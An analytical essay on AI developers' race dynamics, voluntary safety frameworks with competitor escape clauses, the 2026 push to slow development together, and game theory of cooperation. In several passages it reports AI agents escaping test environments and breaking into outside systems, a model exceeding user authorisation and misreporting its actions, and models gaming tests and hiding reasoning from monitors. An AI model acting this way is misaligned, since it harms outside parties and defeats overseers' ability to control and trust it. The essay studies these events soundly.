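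Alliances usually formed along national lines. Players on the Chinese government and company teams often sat and planned together without being told to. American companies also sided with their government, but they often wanted favourable rules in return and were more likely to act without its knowledge. The companies urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves, and some tried to get governments to pay for safety work, much as Olson and Zeckhauser would expect.

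In only a few games did players agree to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with large research resources tried to cheat. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader. Facilitators almost always offered the leading team a chance to delay its most advanced AI for safety reasons, and no team took it. Games tended to end better when players had paused before anyone was close to finishing.

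These are the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and helped write the paper. They kept written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions and give few exact counts. The rules also favoured some of the results. The game had victory conditions, made AI progress deliberately fast and left out start-ups such as OpenAI as players. Dividing the teams by country made national blocs likely from the start. Most players were Europeans or Americans with an interest in AI, so the games are better evidence of how such people imagine China than of how its leaders would act. Players also knew the game would end that day, so they had less reason to protect their reputations than a real company or government has.

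The facilitators became more worried about war between the blocs. They came to think that a good outcome often required an agreement that each state could keep its own form of government, whoever developed the most advanced AI first. Such a guarantee would give the bloc in second place less reason to attack. The facilitators had no ready answer for what would stop the winner from breaking it.

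## Voluntary safety promises and their escape clauses

A developer can also make safety promises without waiting for partners. Anthropic did so in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted such a framework by early 2026. The promises typically take an if-then form. For example, if a model could help people with little training make a biological weapon, the company will add certain safeguards before releasing it.

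If a company keeps such a promise by delaying a model for six months to build better safeguards, it may lose customers to a rival that made no such promise, and people who want dangerous help can use the rival's model. All three companies' frameworks therefore have clauses about less careful competitors.

### What each company may do

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

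| Company | When the clause came in | What the company may do if rivals are less careful | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Lower the safeguards it requires against the same kind of danger | Confirm what the rival did, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Not adopt some of the measures in its framework | None listed |
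| Anthropic | September 2023; widened in October 2024, rewritten in February 2026 | Go ahead without the stronger safeguards it recommends for the whole industry | Keep its existing protections and explain the comparison with rivals in a public report |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave similar reasons for their escape clauses. Both argued that their own safeguards protect the public less if another company releases a dangerous model without safeguards. This is a good argument about misuse, because OpenAI stops few criminals by refusing to help them if a rival's model will. But the argument is poor when the risk is losing control of a model, since one company's uncontrolled AI doesn't make another's any safer. If two companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10 percent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should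 prevent it from using the clause for loss-of-control risks, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the clause as a way to respond to changes among frontier developers. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism from, among others, Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. A less conspicuous passage may matter more. It requires OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to consider the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The conditions in the table don't apply to that decision, so a careless rival can affect what OpenAI releases even if OpenAI never invokes the clause. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases.

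### How Anthropic reversed its starting point

Anthropic's clause was originally much narrower. Williams and Freund report that the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI could help to stop it. The October 2024 version let Anthropic loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also have pressed the US government to act.

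Until February 2026, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but could lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now promises weaker safeguards and will add stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen often, because the weaker safeguards now stay in place by default instead of the strong ones.

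The starting point can decide the outcome even when every company keeps its word. If three companies start with strong safeguards, and each will weaken its own only if it sees a rival with weaker ones, all three keep their safeguards strong. But if all three start with weak safeguards, and each will strengthen its own only once both of the others have, the safeguards stay weak. These are the two stable outcomes of an assurance game.

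Anthropic's new policy is less passive than those of the second group of companies. Anthropic promises to keep its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. If a competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will hold back until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress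 has at least doubled in speed, plausibly because AI was doing the research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI merely kept progress from slowing.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model predicts the least care in this situation, when the leader is barely ahead. Anthropic is still free to pause, and its policy says it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. But that freedom gives a rival little reason to expect Anthropic to pause.

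If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. It must also publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it has done to seek regulation. These steps make the decision harder to hide, but they don't set a level of risk at which Anthropic must stop.

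### Honesty or erosion

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the February rewrite. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found nobody could yet provide the highest level of security for model weights, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

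Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy, in which the company dropped its promise to pause and explained why, but they came to think it was better than the alternatives. Keeping the promise and pausing would, in Anthropic's view, have left it unable to do useful safety research. Keeping the promise and then using the escape clause would have tempted it to understate the extra danger from its models. Williams and Freund also note that under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive duties.

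They are particularly concerned about the loss of the promise to pause, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Even if Anthropic was unlikely to keep the promise, it had value because breaking it would have attracted more public attention than a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release. They also fear that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

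People also disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader pointed out that early writing about such policies had discussed escape clauses. Another replied that a promise to delay a model if necessary would be a strange way to say that the company would delay only if others did too. Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

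The fear of erosion is easiest to see with three companies, each allowed to match the laxest:

| Weeks of testing before a release | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| A and B match C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C drops a week to meet a deadline | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| A and B match C again | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Such clauses let every company drop to the standard of the laxest one. This is worse than turning a minimum standard into an average of what everyone does, which is how critics sometimes describe the effect. The average at the start was almost nine weeks, and all three companies end up at three. If C later goes back to four weeks, the rule doesn't require A and B to follow.

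OpenAI's clause would slow this down, because OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival it is responding to. A and B would stop cutting their testing at slightly above four weeks. But the condition works only if companies judge each other accurately. Suppose each believes its rivals' testing is 10 percent less thorough than it really is. B thinks C's four weeks are worth 3.6, so it cuts its own testing to 3.7 and still believes it is more careful than C. C values B's 3.7 weeks at about 3.3 and cuts to 3.4. Each company thinks it has kept its promise, and testing keeps falling. OpenAI's duty to confirm a rival's conduct rigorously is therefore at least as important as its duty to stay more protective.

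The record up to December 2026 doesn't show this kind of decline in standards. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard in its February rewrite. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training to meet its own standards while its rivals were still releasing models. This is evidence that competition doesn't always make developers lower their standards, but it is weaker evidence about what a company would do if the delay threatened its survival. Anthropic wrote in July that it had not yet had to choose between pausing and keeping up with careless rivals.

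OpenAI has also been slow to update its rules as its models improved. In April 2025 it expected to revise its framework before any model reached the "Critical" level of danger. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still working on the revision in August 2026. By then, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, but it still linked to the April 2025 framework. This didn't break a promise, because OpenAI had only said that it expected to revise the framework first.

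Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode made a broader complaint about Anthropic in October. His list, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes the loss of the promise to stop, Anthropic's enormous purchases of computing power, and its remark that "you can’t do safety from second place". Dario Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, since Amodei's examples show that Anthropic accepts some losses for safety, and Calvin objects that nothing now obliges it to accept larger ones.

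### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing and help another project if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI worried that developers might race in the last stages of development and have no time for precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

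This promise applies the argument for pausing from second place to a company. It complements Anthropic's promise to slow down when it has a clear lead. If Anthropic were well ahead and OpenAI trusted it, OpenAI would join Anthropic's project and Anthropic would take the time to be careful. However, each company would have to admit its position in the race, and OpenAI would also have to accept that Anthropic was safe.

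The charter was still on OpenAI's website after the company's restructuring in October 2025, but OpenAI has never announced that a rival meets the conditions. It can always answer that no project is close enough or careful enough, because the charter names no outside judge. Keeping the promise would also mean giving up far more than it would have in 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory with few customers. By 2026 it had more than a billion weekly users, and its investors and suppliers had committed hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that it would keep competing.

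### The record on earlier promises

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including to test models before release and to protect their weights. Nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 on their public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

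These scores partly measure openness. A company may have good security and say little about it, since details could help thieves. But a promise that outsiders can't check does little to reassure a rival, so low scores are still a problem for developers that want others to trust their restraint.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and four more joined later. Each was to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The promise made no exception for when competitors were careless. Williams and Freund counted 12 frameworks in early 2026, so at least eight of the 20 companies had not published one a year after the deadline.

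Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded those 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored 52 percent. Most companies did not put a number on the risk they would tolerate or state at what point they would pause development. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so they don't show whether a company behaved carefully or kept its word.

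Google and xAI both faced criticism but no penalty for publishing safety documents late. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. xAI promised a final safety framework by May 2025 but did not publish it until August.

A company can also resolve a breach by changing the rule. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its own policy, it found it had finished one set of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Some tests also lacked the safety margin the policy required, and the new version replaced that fixed margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic disclosed these failures itself and had sensible reasons for both changes, since rushed testers did worse work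 and nobody could calculate the margin reliably. But a rival relying on the original text would have received less than it expected.

California has since made some of these promises harder to break. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't say how strict the framework must be, and a company may weaken it if it publishes a justification. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a document to comply with the law, separate from their own safety policies. OpenAI (2026) describes its policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The separation may simply keep legal paperwork out of a technical policy, but it also makes a fine more likely for breaking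 the less demanding legal document than for breaking the broader policy. Calvin objects that Anthropic's legal framework has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

### The White House Accord and the Paris text

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, promised to follow certain procedures, not to reach a particular level of safety. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that their internal controls are to apply during training and after release, and should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems. A company team, an outside auditor and a board committee are to check the controls.

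These terms don't oblige a company to hold back a model while it fixes a problem. This may be why the accord needs no clause about competitors. A developer can hire an auditor whatever its rivals do, but a month's delay hurts it more if they keep going. The companies also choose their own auditors, so a company under pressure could look for a lenient one.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and leaders of AMD and Palantir attended the White House event but didn't sign the accord. President Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. The accord leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators will later make its measures compulsory. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead,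 projecting optimism and self-policing. At the event, Trump also said that whoever won super intelligence would win, and that there would probably be no second place. A company that believed him would have little reason to let an audit delay a release.

The deadlines set on December 3 are the first parts of the accord that outsiders can easily check. But the minimum standards due on January 31, 2027, are internal, so two companies could meet that deadline with very different rules. According to CNA, the companies will only "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. Neither the accord nor the December statement sets a penalty for missing a deadline.

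Under the Paris text of November 9, 2026, outsiders should learn more. President Emmanuel Macron convened a remote meeting of governments and companies, and seven companies signed the text, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Libnanews (2026). Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build in ways to interrupt their models. The signatories support independent assessments of both malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

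Such a directory could help companies judge each other's safeguards more accurately, if the assessors use comparable tests. But the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and the governments haven't agreed on one method. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, offered her country's technical expertise but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

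## The attempt to slow down together in 2026

Safety policies leave each company to decide alone how long to hold a model back. But between June and September 2026, the heads and senior staff of several frontier developers said that the whole industry might have to slow down together. Their conduct over the next few months is a useful test of the theory, because they had said publicly what they wanted before they had to act on it.

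### Anthropic's offer in June

On June 4, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that AI was doing more of the work of building AI. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. If the trend continued, AI systems might design and train their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development so that safety research could keep up.

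They expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In effect, they were claiming that Anthropic is in an assurance game, since in a prisoner's dilemma it would keep racing after its rivals had stopped. But Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer unless the others accepted, so a company that planned to cheat could have made the same offer.

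Favaro and Clark argued that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. The developers would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark warned that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer that carried on in secret could take the lead. One company could pause immediately, but they thought this would mainly change which developer was ahead.

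The timing made some observers suspicious. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, points out that Anthropic had filed confidential papers for a public offering the week before. In February, it had also weakened its promise to pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted the filing. Anthropic had just passed OpenAI to become the most valuable AI developer, at $965 billion, so a joint pause would have frozen the ranking with Anthropic on top. This gave rivals a reason to discount the warning, though it doesn't show that the warning was insincere.

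### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Opinion moved further in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. On July 28, a week after the disclosure, employees of frontier companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for people to understand or control it. They added that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and the rules that would let people control how fast automated AI development advances.

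The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The software developer akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. It contains 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The table's estimates of the share of staff who signed come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and use slightly later counts.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of all signatories | Estimated share of staff |
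|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | no estimate |

The estimate for Google is probably too high, because it assumes a staff of about 10,000 and the whole company employs far more. Mowshowitz found SpaceX conspicuously missing, although Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* includes xAI among the signatories' employers. The list was strongest in its senior signatories, who included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

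Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The statement was therefore partly a company position, not just a staff protest. Endorsing it required little, since a company could support research into ways of slowing down without slowing its own progress.

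Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. The signatories' premise that it is too risky for anyone to slow down alone fits an assurance game equally well, because they didn't say what a developer would do if its rivals had already stopped. If this is an assurance game, the signatures could help by making developers more confident in each other. In the example where a developer has to be two-thirds sure that its rival will slow down, seeing the rival's chief scientist sign might raise its confidence from 60 to 70 percent, which is enough for it to slow down too.

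### OpenAI slows down alone

Three weeks later, OpenAI paused some of its training, a step the statement had described as too costly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited the July break-in and early signs that the company's coming Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said that teams could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

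A large developer could therefore slow down for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals. That is much less than the year or more some researchers want, so the signatories' premise may still hold for a long pause.

Pressure for a joint slowdown continued to grow. In a September 4 letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Four days later, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*).

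### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The July break-in also worried him, because OpenAI's agents had acted as a group and attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

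Amodei thought that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he expected an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. Even on a generous estimate, the American lead over China would allow only nine months. His plan had three steps. In the first, each company would give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety work. The second and third steps were the agreements on pace, among companies in democratic countries and between democratic and authoritarian governments.

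*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, in the Los Angeles Times, summarises Amodei's ranking of possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Tests before release would be harder to agree on, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, and a full pause hardest of all. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. The comparison has a weakness, because a country with fewer missiles could still deter an attack, while a country that kept to a speed limit could lose its lead to one that cheated.

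The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Evaluators can report what a company does, but their presence doesn't slow it down. The essay left Anthropic's position on the pace of development much as it had been in June.

### Endorsements and refusals

Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after Amodei published the essay. Altman agreed that afternoon that the industry needed to pace frontier development. He also said OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

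None of them specified a speed. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Outsiders cannot check this promise because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have gone without it.

Mark Zuckerberg disagreed that the industry needed to coordinate. He argued that customers won't use AI agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for harm, so each developer has good reason to slow down when safety requires it. As an example, he said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He also said Meta had committed most of its computing power to products instead of recursive self-improvement, and that others could do the same. He was still resisting an industry-wide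 slowdown on September 26, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

If Zuckerberg is right, there is no dilemma, because each developer benefits from being careful whatever its rivals do. His argument works well for faults that customers notice, but it is less convincing for accidents during training, before a model has customers. When OpenAI's agents broke into computer systems during an internal test, the victims were outside companies.

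David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He suspected they really wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he also pointed out that they could face enormous lawsuits if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, which would give them a self-interested reason to be cautious.

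President Trump refused to support a slowdown. He said "Whoever wins AI, wins", called the warnings a hoax and argued that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. NDTV Profit's *Traitors, Beware* reports that he also argued the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Vice President JD Vance was milder and acknowledged that AI carries risks.

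Trump's refusal removed most of the support that Amodei's plan needed, because coordination among companies depended partly on the American government and an agreement with China depended on it entirely. The administration had still slowed two companies over the summer, when it made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as Nolan (2026) describes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. At the end of September, it brought six companies into the White House Accord, which set no limit on speed.

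### The record from September to December

OpenAI held back the most after the essay. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to be offline during training found a way to reach a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most powerful models. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

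On September 28, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model that it had planned to release in October. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report its actions accurately. It was also more deceptive in tests than its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It also asked for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases, but it still released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5 and a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Users therefore waited about two to six weeks longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra, although the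 company may have lost more time on models it has not announced.

Two months after Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay, Google showed no sign of slowing its releases. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that the model, released on November 18, was Google's fourth in seven weeks.

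Anthropic's record is mixed. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports, without giving a date, that it delayed the first stage of training of a recent model to strengthen security. But in September it decided not to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis ranked its Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. On November 19 it sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. That money can pay for safety research, but also for much more computing power.

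OpenAI, by contrast, put off its own public offering. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better in private hands. He gave that interview on September 11, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so the decision can't have been a response to the essay unless he knew about it beforehand. Several other pieces of evidence also began too early to measure the effect of September 12:

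| Evidence | Date | Did it begin after September 12? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Announced August 18 | No |
| OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 | Interview of September 11 | No |
| OpenAI's halt to training its strongest models | Late September | Yes, following the incident of September 20 |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | Yes, following poor test results |
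| Google's four releases | Seven weeks to November 18 | The releases did, but probably not most of the development |
| Anthropic's public offering | November 19 | The sale did, but Anthropic had filed by early June |
| OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text | 2022 to November 2026 | Only the last few weeks |

Model releases lag behind development. If a model takes six months to get from the start of training to the public, a developer that halved its efforts on September 12 could keep releasing models on its old schedule until March. The autumn releases are therefore weak evidence of how fast the companies were developing their next models.

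The data in the last row measure progress more directly. OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, the error a model makes when predicting text it has not seen. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Google DeepMind, however, reported in October that its own index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). METR's figure is good evidence that OpenAI's progress sped up in 2026, but most of the period it covers came before the essay, so it reveals little about what the company did after September.

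### Employees who want stronger models held back

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Its sources were more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes two main worries. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to game its tests and get around safeguards, and the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or offer false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

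Some of the employees thought their companies could fix these problems, while others wanted training to stop. Staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees, and worried employees have more reason to speak to a reporter. But the accounts are consistent with the July signatures, and both companies replied that they might slow down or had adopted rules that could slow releases.

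Keeping a model internal would not necessarily slow the race. A company could use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor, and rivals would know less about how far ahead the company was. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson making the related point that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A delay before training slows development much more than a delay before release.

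### Which prediction did best

If unenforced promises don't change behavior, developers should act in the autumn of 2026 much as they would have without the essay. If developers follow their self-interest, each should slow down only where it loses little by doing so. And if the race is an assurance game, developers that see another slow down should slow down too.

The evidence that restraint spread is the weakest. OpenAI announced pauses in August and September, and Google then released models faster. No public report links a pause by Google, SpaceX or a Chinese developer to OpenAI's example. Anthropic's delay might be an exception, but the company gave security as its reason. Still, this is not a fair test of the assurance game, because a few weeks' pause by one company, which others could not confirm, may have been too little to win their trust.

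The evidence that words slowed AI development is weaker than the friendly exchanges of September 12 suggest. OpenAI's first pause came before the essay, and its later steps have other obvious causes, namely an escaped agent and a model that failed its tests. Words did make some difference to less demanding measures, which don't require a company to develop AI more slowly. OpenAI quickly followed Anthropic in promising to admit evaluators, and Fladgate reports that the two companies were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models.

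The prediction that developers slow down when they have little to lose by it fit events best overall. After its agents had broken into other companies' systems, OpenAI risked lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers if it carried on as before. The accidents made slowing down less of a disadvantage compared with racing, and OpenAI held back more than its rivals did. This also explains why developers quickly agreed on evaluators but reached no agreement on speed.

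Explaining OpenAI's pauses by self-interest has two problems. First, Google, Anthropic and Meta also admitted in September that AI agents had escaped from their test environments, but none is known to have paused as much as OpenAI did, perhaps because OpenAI's incidents were the most serious. Second, self-interest can explain almost any decision if nobody measures beforehand what the company would lose. OpenAI did not know how long it would have to stop training its strongest models, and it has said the pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage. Some of its leaders may have accepted that loss because they feared what the models might do.

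Internal documents from before each delay would help to settle this, especially if they include estimates of the cost and discussion of what rivals were doing. The most telling case would be a developer that held back a profitable model even though the model had passed its tests and the developer had had no recent accident. That would be hard to explain by self-interest. If the developer did it because a rival had paused, it would be good evidence that restraint can spread.

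Monthly figures on computing power and pretraining loss from several developers would also help, if they began before June 2026 and continued well into 2027. If public statements had no effect, the trends should continue unbroken through September, except at companies that had accidents. If one company's restraint leads others to slow down, growth at Google or Anthropic should slow in the months after OpenAI's pause and pick up again once OpenAI resumes. If companies slow down because of costs, slowdowns should follow accidents and lawsuits, regardless of what rivals do.

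OpenAI has taken a step towards providing such figures. An AI-assisted summary of a company post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI published its data partly to help establish a common measure of progress. The company proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. It hasn't said where the first threshold should be.

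## What could hold an agreement together without an enforcer

The companies that endorsed pacing in September 2026 expect to compete with each other for years. If one breaks a promise to slow down, the others can speed up again, and that prospect may be enough to make each company keep its promise. Political scientists developed this idea in the 1980s to explain why states cooperate as often as they do with no government above them.

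In *Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986), edited by Kenneth Oye, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane named three conditions that help parties cooperate: their interests overlap, they care about the future, and there are few of them. In Axelrod's best-known example, British and German units that faced each other for weeks in the trenches of World War I often avoided shooting to kill, because each knew that the other could retaliate the next day. Keohane argued that international institutions help even when they can't punish anyone, because they collect information about who is keeping the rules.

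### Repeated play and late detection

Suppose two developers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they played only once, both would race, but with repeated rounds each can hold back until the other races and then race in every later round.

Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a point in the next round is worth today. If δ is 0.8, a point in the next round is worth 0.8 now and a point in the round after that is worth 0.64. The two choices are worth:

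holding back = 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3/(1 − δ)

racing = 5 + δ + δ² + ... = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that holding back is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Restraint can last if each developer values the next round at least half as much as this one.

This assumes that the rival notices at once. If it takes k rounds to notice, the cheater gets 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes:

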